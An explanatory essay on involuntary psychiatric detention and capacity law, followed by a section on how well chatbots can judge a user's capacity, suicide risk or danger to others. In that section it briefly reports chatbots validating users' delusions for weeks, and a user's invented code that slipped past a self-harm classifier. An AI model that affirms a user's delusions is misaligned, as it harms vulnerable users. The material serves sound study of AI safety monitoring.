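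The study still matters to the debate over wider commitment criteria, because a wider test mainly affects borderline cases. It shifts the burden of proof onto legislators who want to detain more people. They usually assume that a few days in hospital will do no harm, even if it doesn't help, and in Pittsburgh that assumption seems to have been wrong. Other places should check their own results before widening the criteria, and *Taking an Evidence-Based Approach to Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* calls for systematic data collection to make this possible.

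### Compulsory treatment in the community

Courts in many places can also order people to accept psychiatric treatment while they live at home. This avoids some of the harms of hospitalisation, since patients can keep their jobs and homes. *The Pendulum Swings* cites a California state report on programmes in 27 counties, in which participants had 52 percent fewer hospitalisations, 41 percent fewer contacts with the police and 61 percent less violent behaviour.

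These figures don't show that compulsion works. People usually enter such programmes after a series of crises, when their problems are near their worst, so many of them would have improved anyway. They also get more services than before, and those services might have helped just as much without a court order.

A randomised trial can separate the effect of the order from the effect of the services. In the English OCTET trial, which Tom Burns and colleagues published in 2013, 336 patients with psychosis left hospital either on a community treatment order or on a form of supervised leave that was usually much shorter. Within a year, 36 percent of each group had been readmitted. The trial could not include patients whom doctors thought too risky to randomise, but it is better evidence about compulsion than the Californian figures.

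The evidence that treatment itself helps is better. MacArthur patients who attended treatment sessions more often were less violent, though people who keep appointments may be less violent anyway. Emanuel and colleagues cite research in which lithium and other psychiatric drugs reduced deaths, and a study in which offenders reoffended less when judges made mental health treatment a condition of probation. The probation study is some evidence for compulsory treatment, but it concerns people who had already committed a crime.

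Evidence that commitment works is especially limited for addiction, which California recently added to its commitment criteria. The American Psychiatric Association neither endorses nor opposes committing people for substance use, because nobody has shown that it works. Patients may also be more likely to overdose after they leave.

Patients disagree about whether detention helped them. In a 2009 study by Stefan Priebe and colleagues, 40 percent of English patients interviewed a year after an involuntary admission thought it had been justified. Some of them may not have been able to see that at the time. But other studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite found that patients who felt coerced were less satisfied with their care and more likely to attempt suicide later. Feeling coerced may not have caused those attempts, since the most distressed patients may also be the ones staff coerce most.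 The link is still a reason to offer voluntary treatment first, and Allegheny County could offer more of it. Its intensive community team, which visits people with serious mental illness three to five times a week, had room for only about 25 new patients in 2024, while a typical involuntary hospital stay cost about $8,375.

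## When capacity and dangerousness point in different directions

English hospitals can medicate a detained patient who has the capacity to refuse the drug. In several American states, the hospital must first persuade a court that the patient lacks capacity, except in an emergency. Some reformers would replace both systems with a law based on capacity alone. Norway adopted part of that idea in 2017, but involuntary treatment there has since become more common.

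The table shows what can happen to people with a serious mental disorder in England and in Wisconsin.

| | The disorder makes them dangerous | They are not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **They have capacity** | England: hospitals can detain them and treat the disorder despite their refusal. Wisconsin: courts can commit them, but they can refuse medication except in an emergency. | In both places, they can refuse treatment and go home. |
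| **They lack capacity** | England: hospitals can detain them and treat the disorder. Wisconsin: courts can commit them and order medication. | England: doctors can treat them in their best interests. Wisconsin: a guardian or an agent they appointed can make ordinary medical decisions, but commitment requires proof of probable severe harm. |

The table simplifies English law. Until the new detention criteria come into force, a hospital can detain someone for the sake of their health without showing that serious harm is likely, so some people with capacity who seem to belong in the top right-hand box can't go home. Detention also permits treatment only for the mental disorder, so surgeons who wanted to remove CG's tumour needed a finding that he lacked capacity, however ill he was.

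### Capable patients who are dangerous

American states justify commitment under two powers. Rogers explains that *parens patriae* lets a state care for people who cannot care for themselves, on the assumption that they can't make an informed decision about treatment. The police power lets a state protect public safety and doesn't depend on that assumption. A court that commits a man for threatening his brother-in-law is using the police power. It doesn't follow that he must also take an antipsychotic, since keeping him on a locked ward already protects the brother-in-law.

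Two state courts drew roughly this conclusion in the 1980s. Rubie Rogers and other patients at Boston State Hospital had sued over forced medication. In *Rogers v. Commissioner of the Department of Mental Health* (1983), the highest court in Massachusetts held that committed patients keep the right to make treatment decisions until a judge finds them incompetent. The judge must then try to decide as the patient would if competent.

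New York's highest court reached a similar result in *Rivers v. Katz* (1986). A hospital there must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the patient lacks the capacity to make a reasoned decision about treatment. Even then, the judge has to consider the drug's benefits, its side effects and any less intrusive alternative. Doctors can treat a patient who is an immediate danger without a hearing, but only while the emergency lasts.

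The court based *Rivers* on New York's constitution, and the federal constitution protects patients less. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the US Supreme Court let a prison medicate a dangerous, mentally ill inmate against his will without a finding that he was incompetent, as long as the treatment was in his medical interest.

The psychiatrists Paul Appelbaum and Thomas Gutheil complained in 1979 that patients who could refuse medication were "rotting with their rights on". A hospital that can't treat a patient may have to hold them for longer, which makes the ward something like a prison for people who have not been convicted. The objection is serious, but it applies to fewer patients than it might seem. Most involuntary patients have low capacity to decide about their treatment, and American judges have authorised medication in most of the cases that hospitals bring to them.

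English patients have no equivalent right. *Fusion of mental health and incapacity legislation* (Dawson and Szmukler, 2006) explains that detained patients in Britain generally lose the right to refuse psychiatric treatment until they are discharged, whatever their capacity. Some treatments, such as brain surgery for mental disorder, are exceptions. C, the Broadmoor patient, could therefore refuse the amputation of his foot because he had capacity, but could not refuse medication for his schizophrenia on that basis.

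The Mental Health Act 2025 will give patients who have capacity more protection when they refuse medication, starting when they are detained instead of after three months of medication. To medicate such a patient, a doctor will need a "compelling reason" and a certificate from an independent doctor, who must first consult a nurse and another professional involved in the patient's care. Doctors will also no longer be able to bypass these safeguards just because a patient with capacity urgently needs relief from serious suffering.

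However, the definition of "compelling reason" is surprisingly easy to meet. Suppose two drugs are appropriate for a patient, and she refuses one but accepts the other. Her doctor has no compelling reason to give her the one she refused. If she refuses both, the doctor has a compelling reason to give her either. The Act will therefore let capable patients choose between treatments, but not refuse treatment altogether.

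*Rivers* seems the better rule for patients detained only to protect other people. Forcing a drug on a capable man for somebody else's benefit needs a stronger justification than confining him, especially if confinement already prevents the harm. Even English law makes this distinction for infectious disease, since a magistrate can order a person with tuberculosis to stay in hospital but not to take medication. The drawback is that if the man's illness makes him dangerous and he keeps refusing treatment, the hospital has no good way to make his release safe.

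### Wisconsin's fifth standard

People who can't make a treatment decision but have not threatened anyone raise the opposite problem. Narrow commitment laws can leave them untreated until they become dangerous, as the families who lobbied Oregon's legislature complained. Wisconsin's answer is the last of its five legal definitions of dangerousness, known as the fifth standard. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals, in *Jackson County v. D.C.* (2026), lists what the state must show:

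1. The person is mentally ill.
2. Because of the illness, the person is not competent to make decisions about medication or treatment.
3. The person will probably need treatment to prevent further disability or deterioration.
4. If untreated, the person will probably lack services necessary for health or safety.
5. If untreated, the person will probably suffer severe mental, emotional or physical harm, and as a result lose the ability to live independently or to control their thoughts or actions.

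"Probably" here means "much more likely than not", and the evidence must be clear and convincing. Unlike Oregon's test of danger to oneself, Wisconsin's fifth standard counts mental and emotional harm. Wisconsin can therefore act before a person is starving or violent, but only if that person can't make the treatment decision.

This combination is more defensible than either test alone because it leaves capable people free to refuse and doesn't force treatment on someone merely for failing a capacity test. Its weakness is that a court may treat a description of the illness as proof of the harm, since nearly anyone with untreated schizophrenia who denies being ill will seem to need treatment and to be unlikely to seek it.

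This happened to D.C., who had schizophrenia. A court found him unfit to stand trial on charges from a high-speed police chase, and the county then applied to commit him. Its main evidence of physical harm was that he had refused several meals, although he was eating again and neither expert thought he was underweight. When lawyers asked the psychiatrist whether D.C. would get worse without treatment, he answered, "I don't know." A psychologist thought D.C. would, but when asked how, he mostly described D.C.'s symptoms and said that D.C. lacked insight.

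The trial judge committed D.C. for six months, and another order later extended the commitment. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals reversed both decisions in April 2026 because the county had not proved that he was dangerous. Both commitments had expired by then, so the appeal did little for D.C., though it may help later patients.

### Does a dangerousness test discriminate?

Many legal systems can detain a man with schizophrenia for what he might do, even if he has decision-making capacity. They normally can't detain an equally dangerous heavy drinker with no recognised mental disorder until he commits a crime. Dawson and Szmukler call this discrimination, and think the law should allow detention for dangerousness either for everyone, with or without a mental disorder, or for no one.

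The obvious justifications for the difference are weak. Psychiatrists can't predict violence accurately enough to make a diagnosis a good substitute for a crime. *We should replace conventional mental health law with capacity-based law* (Szmukler and Kelly, 2016), a debate in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, notes that people with mental illness commit only a small share of serious violence. If the justification is that illness has taken away the man's control over his decisions, the court could test that directly by assessing his capacity.

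A better defence is that hospitals can treat the illness. Wisconsin, for example, requires that a committed person's condition be treatable. But some heavy drinkers respond to treatment too, and few people would conclude that the state should detain them all. The state does detain some people without mental disorders for what they might do. Judges refuse bail to dangerous defendants, and public health officials can isolate people with infections. But those powers depend on a criminal charge or on an infection that anyone could catch. The discrimination objection therefore seems right about patients who have capacity, although it doesn't settle whether the state should detain fewer people with mental disorders or more people without them.

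### One law for body and mind

Dawson and Szmukler would detain fewer people. They propose a fusion law, a single statute in which incapacity is the main ground for all treatment without consent, whether the patient has psychosis, dementia or a head injury. Doctors and, in some cases, police could intervene in an emergency if they had reasonable grounds to believe that a person lacked capacity and was refusing necessary treatment. Specialists would then examine the person at set intervals, and a court or tribunal would decide whether treatment could continue. Any extra safeguards for intrusive treatments would apply to both surgery and psychiatric drugs.

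The man who threatens his brother-in-law would go home, unless he had committed a crime for which the police could arrest him. CG would have his operation, with the protections that detained psychiatric patients get now. Some psychiatric patients would get treatment earlier, because doctors would not have to wait for a threat of harm. The proposal would therefore reduce coercion in some cases and increase it in others.

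Dawson and Szmukler would sometimes let doctors treat a patient who has capacity and refuses. Suppose a court finds a man not guilty of a serious offence by reason of insanity, and he then regains capacity and refuses medication. Because he can't go to prison, they would let doctors treat him if there were reliable evidence that he had done the act and that his disorder had contributed significantly to it, and if the treatment were likely to reduce the risk that he would do it again. They also suggest that patients who repeatedly regain capacity on medication and then stop taking it might have to keep their capacity for some time before doctors must respect a refusal.

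Both exceptions allow compulsory treatment of people who have capacity and a mental disorder, which is what the proposal was meant to end. The first is easier to defend because it depends on something the man has done. The second would let a hospital treat a patient who passes every capacity test if its doctors expect him to fail one later.

Dawson and Szmukler acknowledge two other difficulties. More offenders who have personality disorders but retain capacity might go to prison instead of hospital. Also, at the time, nobody had studied how reliable capacity assessments are in the emergencies in which commitment usually begins. Cairns's study found good agreement between trained researchers interviewing patients who had already been admitted, but it did not test assessments by police officers at people's homes.

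Szmukler, Daw and Dawson later drafted *A model law fusing incapacity and mental health legislation*. A response, *Harnessing the power of fusion*, argues that the reason for combining the two bodies of law may be "irremediably flawed", and warns about the effects on patients with ordinary medical conditions. Many patients on medical wards lack capacity, and holding a tribunal for each one who pulled at a drip would overwhelm the hospital. A fusion law would therefore need simpler procedures for brief and minor interventions, but those procedures might resemble the separate system the law replaced.

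### Northern Ireland's unfinished experiment

Northern Ireland passed a fusion law, the Mental Capacity Act, in 2016. The Northern Ireland Department of Health's *Mental Capacity Act Background* explains that once the Act is fully in force, it will replace the Mental Health Order of 1986 for everyone aged 16 or over. Its rules on research, patients' money and deprivation of liberty took effect in late 2019. But if staff can detain someone under the 1986 Order, they must still use it, even if the person also meets the new Act's conditions for detention.

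The new law therefore doesn't yet apply to the patients for whom fusion would make the most difference, so ten years after the Act passed, nobody knows whether fusion works. Lynch, Hann and Flynn (2025), in *The Mental Capacity Act (Northern Ireland) 2016*, report that the government had still not fully introduced the Act. In July 2026, the government published a new code of practice for the 1986 Order (*Department of Health Launches Revised Mental Health Order Code of Practice*, 2026), so it seems to expect to keep using the Order for a while.

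### What happened in Norway

Norway's reform is less ambitious, but there is much more evidence about it. Since September 2017, Norwegian hospitals have generally been able to detain or treat patients involuntarily only if the patients lack capacity. The rule does not apply if the patient's own life is in danger, or if the patient poses an imminent and serious danger to someone else's life or health. Hospitals can therefore still detain and treat dangerous patients who have capacity, as in England. The reform mainly protects people with capacity who are not dangerous but whose doctors think they need treatment.

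The government hoped this would reduce coercion. According to Jorem, Førde and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of introducing a capacity-based mental health law in Norway*, it fell at first and then rose. The changes between 2016 and 2022 were:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Involuntary admissions per head of population | Up 10% |
| People under compulsory treatment in the community, per head | Up 17% |
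| Decisions to treat patients involuntarily | Almost tripled |

The last figure is the most alarming and probably the most misleading. Norwegian law required a formal compulsory order for patients who lacked capacity, even if they did not resist treatment. As doctors paid more attention to capacity, they probably issued orders for many patients they had previously treated without an order. Those patients may have gained a right of review without any change in their care.

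The number of psychiatric beds per head also fell by 30 percent between 2011 and 2021, drug-induced psychosis may have become more common, and the pandemic began. Involuntary admissions had already been rising before the reform. Most likely, the capacity rule did little to reduce detention but did not cause the increase. Records from two hospital regions show no significant increase in the use of danger as a ground for compulsory treatment in the community, so doctors there don't seem to have evaded the rule by calling more patients dangerous.

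Jorem and colleagues interviewed 60 patients, relatives, clinicians and lawyers in 2018, and 26 of them again about four years later. Many thought the law had made staff more aware of patients' autonomy and led to longer conversations about treatment. But clinicians also said that they now had to wait until people were more seriously ill, and that patients who regained capacity on medication often left, stopped taking it and relapsed. Families said they had to look after people hospitals would once have kept. Readmissions did not rise significantly overall, but they rose among patients who also misused drugs or alcohol.

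Some clinicians blamed the standard of proof, since the law required that a patient "obviously" lack capacity. In the cut-off formula, this put the probability of incapacity needed to override a refusal close to 1. Helsedirektoratet's *Informasjon og invitasjon til webinar om endringer i psykisk helsevernloven* (2026), a letter from Norway's health directorate, explains that since June 1, 2026, incapacity has only had to be more than 50 percent likely, much as in England. Hospitals also no longer need a compulsory order to treat patients who lack capacity and don't resist, though a review commission must check the decision.

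These changes will make the next statistics hard to interpret. The lower standard of proof could increase compulsory treatment, while the rule for patients who don't resist should reduce the number of formal orders even if doctors treat the same people. Researchers will need to count all patients treated without valid consent, whether or not there is a formal order.

Some Norwegian politicians want to drop the capacity rule. Stortinget's *Innst. 189 S (2025–2026)* (2026), a report by the parliamentary health committee, records that Progress Party and Centre Party members proposed returning to the pre-2017 law. They argued that patients now get help too late and that police spend more time dealing with mentally ill people. The majority cited an expert panel that had recommended keeping the rule. The panel thought that shortages of staff, training and voluntary treatment were limiting what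 the law could achieve, and this explanation fits the evidence better than blaming the rule alone.

### The UN committee's objection to both tests

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors the convention interpreted this requirement in *General Comment No. 1* (2014). The comment distinguishes legal capacity, which means holding rights and having one's decisions count in law, from mental capacity, which means skill at making decisions. It concludes that a lack of this skill never justifies taking away legal capacity.

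The committee objects to capacity tests mainly because states apply them mostly to disabled people and because the tests presume that an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of someone's mind. Experts could hardly agree at all about the capacity of people with mild Alzheimer's disease, which is good evidence for the second objection. The committee also regards forced psychiatric treatment as a violation of the convention, and its 2015 guidelines on liberty reject supposed dangerousness as a reason to detain disabled people.

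The committee wants supported decision-making in place of both tests. A person might choose a friend, a relative or someone who has had the same illness to explain the options, help them express a view and make sure others listen. The support may be intensive, but the decision remains the person's own. If serious efforts fail to establish what the person wants, others should act on the "best interpretation" of their will and preferences rather than on their best interests.

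Many psychiatrists thought this went much too far. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights* (2015) that an absolute ban on involuntary treatment would endanger other rights of people with mental illness, including their rights to health, liberty and life. Someone who refused treatment while psychotic might die or be imprisoned for something he did because he was ill.

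Governments have also resisted the committee's interpretation, which carries weight but does not bind them. When Norway ratified the convention, it declared that it understood the text to allow compulsory treatment as a last resort, with legal safeguards. A Centre Party member, quoted in the report by Stortinget, used this declaration to argue that Norway could drop its capacity rule. Mental Helse's *Horingssvar til Dokument 8 85 S Representantforslag om tiltak for bedre behandling* (2026), a submission from a Norwegian organisation for mental health service users, argued instead that extending compulsion without moving to a capacity-based model with decision support would be hard to reconcile with the convention. A capacity-based model would still fall short of what the committee wants, because it lets doctors override some people.

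The hardest cases for the committee are those in which a person's wishes conflict. CG wanted to be well and did not want surgery. Szmukler suggested in 2019 that "will" should mean a person's deeper and more stable commitments, and that "preferences" should mean what they say they want now. On his definitions, others could sometimes follow the will against the preference. This distinction helps to describe CG's case, but someone still has to decide which wish is deeper and whether illness has distorted the other, and that is very close to assessing capacity.

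Support is still worth providing before anyone overrides a patient's choice. The Northern Ireland Department of Health describes its Act as "fundamentally a supported decision making statute", since staff must give all practicable help before they can find that a person lacks capacity. The committee argues persuasively that people should get much more help, but its claim that help will always be enough is much less convincing, because a delusion may persist however much people the patient trusts explain.

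### Consenting in advance to being overruled

A woman with bipolar disorder might have had three manic episodes. Each time, she slept less and less, spent her savings and lost her job before anyone could get her into hospital. When she is well, she wishes somebody would stop her sooner. But early in an episode she is cheerful and articulate, and would probably pass a capacity assessment. She is also not yet dangerous, so neither ground for overriding her choice applies.

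In a self-binding directive, a patient who has capacity consents in advance to treatment or admission in specified circumstances, even if she refuses when they arise. People often call it a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

The Netherlands has had a specific law on these directives since 2008 and included them in its new mental health statute in 2020. A person aged 16 or over draws up the directive with the professional responsible for their care, specifying what should trigger compulsory care, what that care should be and how long it may last. A judge must still authorise the care when it is needed. Dutch law counts serious financial damage as harm, so the woman would not have to wait until her life was at risk.

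Few Dutch patients seem to have made such directives. In a 2023 interview study by Laura van Melle and colleagues, service users and professionals in the Netherlands saw the directives as a way to get earlier care and avoid harm while respecting patients' autonomy. But they described practical problems, including low awareness of them and uncertainty about when to put them into effect.

The best survey evidence comes from Britain. Tania Gergel and colleagues, in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), analysed written answers from 565 people who said they had bipolar disorder. The directives were supported by 463 (82 percent) and rejected by 65, while 37 were ambivalent. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Some opponents thought their wishes during an episode were just as valid, or worried about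 human rights. People who volunteer for an online survey and write a comment may not be typical, but a majority this large is hard to reconcile with the idea that patients see all compulsion as an attack on their autonomy.

England has not gone as far. *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act*, a guide by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, describes the "advance choice documents" in the *Mental Health Act 2025*, in which people can record their wishes about treatment or admission in case they later lose capacity. Such a document can't authorise detention by itself. The Act also gives more force to advance refusals than to advance requests. Doctors will need a compelling reason to give a drug that a patient validly refused before losing capacity, but a patient who asked in advance for early admission may not get it.

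If the woman lacks capacity when she refuses treatment, following her directive is easy to justify, because it is excellent evidence of what she would want. It is much harder to justify if she still has capacity, because people with capacity can normally change their minds, and she may have discovered a good reason to stay out of hospital this time. The usual answer is that when she wrote the directive, she knew from experience how the episode would end. Her prediction is much better than one a risk tool could make from people who resemble her, but it could still be wrong.

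It therefore makes sense to follow a patient's directive over a refusal she makes with capacity only if the directive describes specific signs from earlier episodes, such as three nights without sleep, and limits the intervention to a short admission. She should also be able to cancel it whenever she is well. Someone outside her treatment team should help her write it and confirm that she has capacity, because a patient who wants to leave hospital may sign almost anything her doctor gives her.

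## What an AI system can tell about a user's capacity or danger

A chatbot can often recognise that a user is talking about suicide or describing a delusion. This is not enough to establish that the user lacks capacity or is likely to hurt someone, because a chatbot usually has no information except what the user types. Even a very accurate detector of violent plans would mostly flag harmless people if it screened everyone who uses a popular chatbot, because very few of them are planning violence.

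### What a chatbot has to work with

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text in reply to what a user writes. The table compares what a chatbot normally has with what a clinician has on a hospital ward.

| | Clinician | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Can see and examine them | Has only text, and may not know who is typing |
| History | Medical records and earlier admissions | What the user says, plus earlier chats if it has a memory |
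| Other people | Can question relatives, nurses and the family doctor | Has only the user's account of them |
| The decision | A particular treatment with known risks | Often no decision, or one that the user describes |
| Time | Can treat an infection and come back tomorrow | Must wait for the user to return |

Suppose the man who threatens his brother-in-law types the threat into a chatbot. A psychiatrist could phone the brother-in-law, look for earlier assaults in the records and watch how the man behaves on the ward. The chatbot has no way to check whether he has a brother-in-law, and he might be drunk, joking or writing a play.

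Chatbots sometimes have evidence that no clinician has. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old. Before her death, she confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

A chatbot may also encounter a user's psychosis before a doctor does. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61 percent of the "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre were people in their first episode. Such patients may have no psychiatric history for a clinician to consult. But the concern in these cases is that chatbots validate distorted beliefs, and a chatbot that has agreed with a delusion for weeks is unlikely to assess it well.

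### The four abilities in a conversation

Expressing a choice is the easiest of the four abilities to test in text. The user either states a decision or doesn't. A chatbot with memory could notice if the decision changed every day, but the chatbot could not tell whether a relative was dictating the answers.

A chatbot can test, up to a point, whether a user understands a proposed operation. It can explain the operation one paragraph at a time, ask the user to explain it back in their own words and repeat whatever they missed, for longer than staff on a busy ward could. But the user can scroll up or paste in an answer from elsewhere, so a good paraphrase is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be at the bedside. The user may also paraphrase badly only because they are tired or writing in a second language. The chatbot also doesn't know what the surgeon told the user.

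Judging appreciation usually requires facts from outside the conversation. CG's doctors knew that he was wrong about his tumour because they had diagnosed it. If he had told a chatbot that his eyesight was bad and he needed new glasses, the remark would have seemed ordinary. Some beliefs are easier to judge without medical evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a user who thinks that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts. Even then, the delusion might have nothing to do with any decision the user has to make.

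A chatbot can test a user's reasoning by asking for their reasons and comparing them with the choice, but it may have supplied those reasons itself. A user who has asked it for the best arguments against chemotherapy can repeat them fluently without having weighed them.

Capacity is always specific to a particular decision, and most conversations don't involve a decision that anybody proposes to override. At most, a chatbot could normally give someone else a reason to carry out a proper assessment.

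### Sorting prepared cases

Language models do much better when specialists have already examined the person. Researchers at a teaching hospital in Ordu tested language models on the records of 234 adults whom Turkish civil courts had referred to a hospital between 2018 and 2024 (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*). A board of three specialists had examined each person and advised the court whether that person needed a guardian. This question is broader than capacity for one decision, because a guardian may take over most of a person's affairs.

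Two forensic specialists turned each file into a short case description, or vignette, that left out the board's conclusion. The researchers gave three models the vignettes and the text of the law, and asked each model to choose one legal category. The table shows how often the models matched the board. It leaves out the category for addiction and reckless spending, which had only one case.

| Board's recommendation | Cases | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
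|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardian needed | 34 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |
| A legal adviser (Article 429) | 18 | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Guardianship for old age, disability or illness, at the person's request (Article 408) | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| Full guardianship for mental disorder (Article 405) | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| All cases | 234 | 86.3% | 82.5% | 79.5% |

The models' agreement with the board beyond chance, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. This is respectable, and ward clinicians often agree less closely with a structured assessment. But recommending full guardianship for everybody would have matched the board 66 percent of the time, and the models were weakest in the middle categories, where a second opinion would be most useful. In the Article 408 cases, they mostly recommended full guardianship, which restricts freedom more than the board thought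 necessary.

The vignettes were partly to blame. Article 408 applies only if the person asks for a guardian, and the vignettes didn't say whether the person had asked for one. The models were also consistent in their mistakes. When the researchers repeated the test a month later, 94 to 97 percent of the answers were the same.

A sensible-sounding explanation is weak evidence that a model's recommendation is right. Specialists flagged only four of 702 answers for lacking a justification or ignoring a milder option, yet in the 27 Article 408 cases alone, the three models gave 59 answers that differed from the board's.

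Assessing a live user would be much harder. The sample vignette describes a 72-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who had "difficulty comprehending the interview" and whose psychiatrist found impaired insight and judgment. Somebody had already interviewed her, decided which observations mattered and put them into medical language, so the model only had to match the findings to a category. The courts had also picked out people whose capacity was in doubt. The board recommended some form of protection for 85 percent of them, and a far smaller share of chatbot users would need it.

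All three companies have since released more capable models, which may handle the middle categories better. But a model can't tell whether the woman asked for a guardian if the vignette leaves that out.

An earlier study at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, shows how much a model's answer can depend on who words the question. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) gave older models 44 invented cases about patient autonomy, six of them on capacity. The models at first agreed poorly with a panel of five physicians, with kappas between 0 and 0.32. After the researchers reworked the prompts, the kappas rose to between 0.73 and 0.82. However, they used the same 44 cases to rework the prompts and to calculate the final scores, and some of the new wording hinted strongly at the answer, which users in trouble do not do when they describe their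 problems. In a case about a nine-year-old with a broken elbow, the researchers first asked whether the surgeon could go ahead, then changed the question to whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority".

### Detecting suicide risk

Researchers have studied suicide more than capacity, and much of this work comes from companies that sell mental health services. In *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (2024), Lee, Mohebbi and colleagues at Brightside Health, which treats patients online, used what 340 new patients had written about how they felt, usually in about 50 words. When they joined, 140 had suicidal thoughts and a plan, and the other 200 never reported suicidal thoughts. Six of the company's senior clinicians and GPT-4, a model now long out of date, predicted from the text which patients would report a plan.

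When they had only a short text, even psychiatrists and psychologists with at least ten years' experience identified on average just 53 percent of the patients who were planning suicide at the time. GPT-4 identified 62 percent but raised more false alarms. The researchers then told both the clinicians and GPT-4 whether each patient had attempted suicide before. The share of flagged patients who really had a plan rose from 69 to 77 percent for the clinicians and fell from 60 to 54 percent for GPT-4, which seems to have given the history too much weight.

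Real conversations are longer, and newer systems do better with them. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash has a separate classifier that looks for signs of suicide and self-harm. To find what the classifier had missed, the researchers had a language model check the conversations, and clinicians then read those that only the language model had flagged.

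The clinicians confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed. In 77 of these, Ash itself had still directed the user to crisis services. It had not done so in the other three, which all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, and the classifier missed later messages written only in the code.

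This procedure could not reveal conversations that both the classifier and the language model had missed, so clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without knowing how the model had rated them. Six were about suicide or self-harm. The model had flagged all six and five others, which gives it a sensitivity of 100 percent and a specificity of 99.2 percent. These results are impressive, but six cases are very few, and the true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent. The clinicians in the main audit agreed on 97 percent of the conversations, but they were deciding whether a conversation contained signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, which is much easier than deciding whether the person would act on such thoughts.

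Simulated conversations let researchers set the user's level of risk in advance. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, did this to check a safety test developed at Spring Health, the mental health company they work for. Language models played users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with general-purpose chatbots. Clinicians employed by the company rated how safely the chatbots had responded, and agreed with each other fairly well (0.77 on a scale much like kappa). A language model using the same scoring guide agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81.

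The AI and the clinicians were both rating the chatbots' behaviour, not the users' danger, so this doesn't prove that AI can judge suicide risk as well as a clinician. When the clinicians rated the users' risk, they chose the scripted level 72 percent of the time, and in 53 of the 59 mismatches they rated it below that level. Some of the simulated users probably portrayed their scripted risk poorly, but a real person who is hiding how bad things are might look much the same.

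Chatbots often don't ask the questions a clinician could ask when unsure about a person's risk. By the language model's ratings, the chatbots in half of the Spring Health conversations failed to establish whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), who had no product of their own to promote, found something similar in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*. The researchers, from UL Research Institutes and Sentio University, had 43 clinicians and trainees play clients who revealed one risk factor after another to an open-source model. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to go on talking. Other models may behave differently, but a model that stops inviting the user to talk at this point loses the evidence it would need to distinguish ordinary distress from an emergency.

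Tests of ChatGPT's version for teenagers, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, suggest that warnings can fail in practice. The version is meant to alert parents to dangerous conversations. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert came. One tester wrote that she needed "to make a plan to end it" (Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*). Tech Times UK reports a total of two parent alerts across 450 prompts (*ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

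OpenAI disputes the findings. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, the company said that alerts can take hours to start working on a newly linked account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. A missing alert doesn't prove that the system failed to recognise the danger, because the danger may not have met the company's threshold for an alert, or the alert may not have been delivered.

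### How many users show signs of crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent show explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Bentley and colleagues convert the second figure to roughly 1.2 million people a week. By the same arithmetic, the first would be about 560,000.

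These are rough estimates of what people type, not counts of people who are ill. OpenAI warned that small changes in method could have a large effect on the estimates for such rare events, and compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in a thousand would produce more false alarms than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The true figures could be much lower, since the announcement gives no error rate, or higher, since the estimates miss users who don't type what they are thinking.

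The language model's flags in the Ash study would also be correct less often if conversations about suicide or self-harm were rarer. These conversations made up 1 percent of the study's random sample, and 55 percent of the model's flags were correct. If the model were just as accurate in a group where the share was 0.15 percent, only about 15 percent of its flags would be correct.

### Screening a billion users for violence

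OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company acts when it detects that someone may be planning violence, for example by cutting off their access. The suicide studies provide little evidence about how well such detection could work, because suicidal users have often chosen to confide in the chatbot, whereas someone planning an attack has good reason to hide the plan. Violent language is also common in fiction, games and ordinary anger.

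Suppose a company had an excellent detector for users planning violence, with 99 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity. A billion people use its chatbot, and 10,000 of them are planning violence.

- It correctly flags 99 percent of the 10,000, which is 9,900 people, and misses 100.
- It wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 999,990,000, which is 999,990 people.
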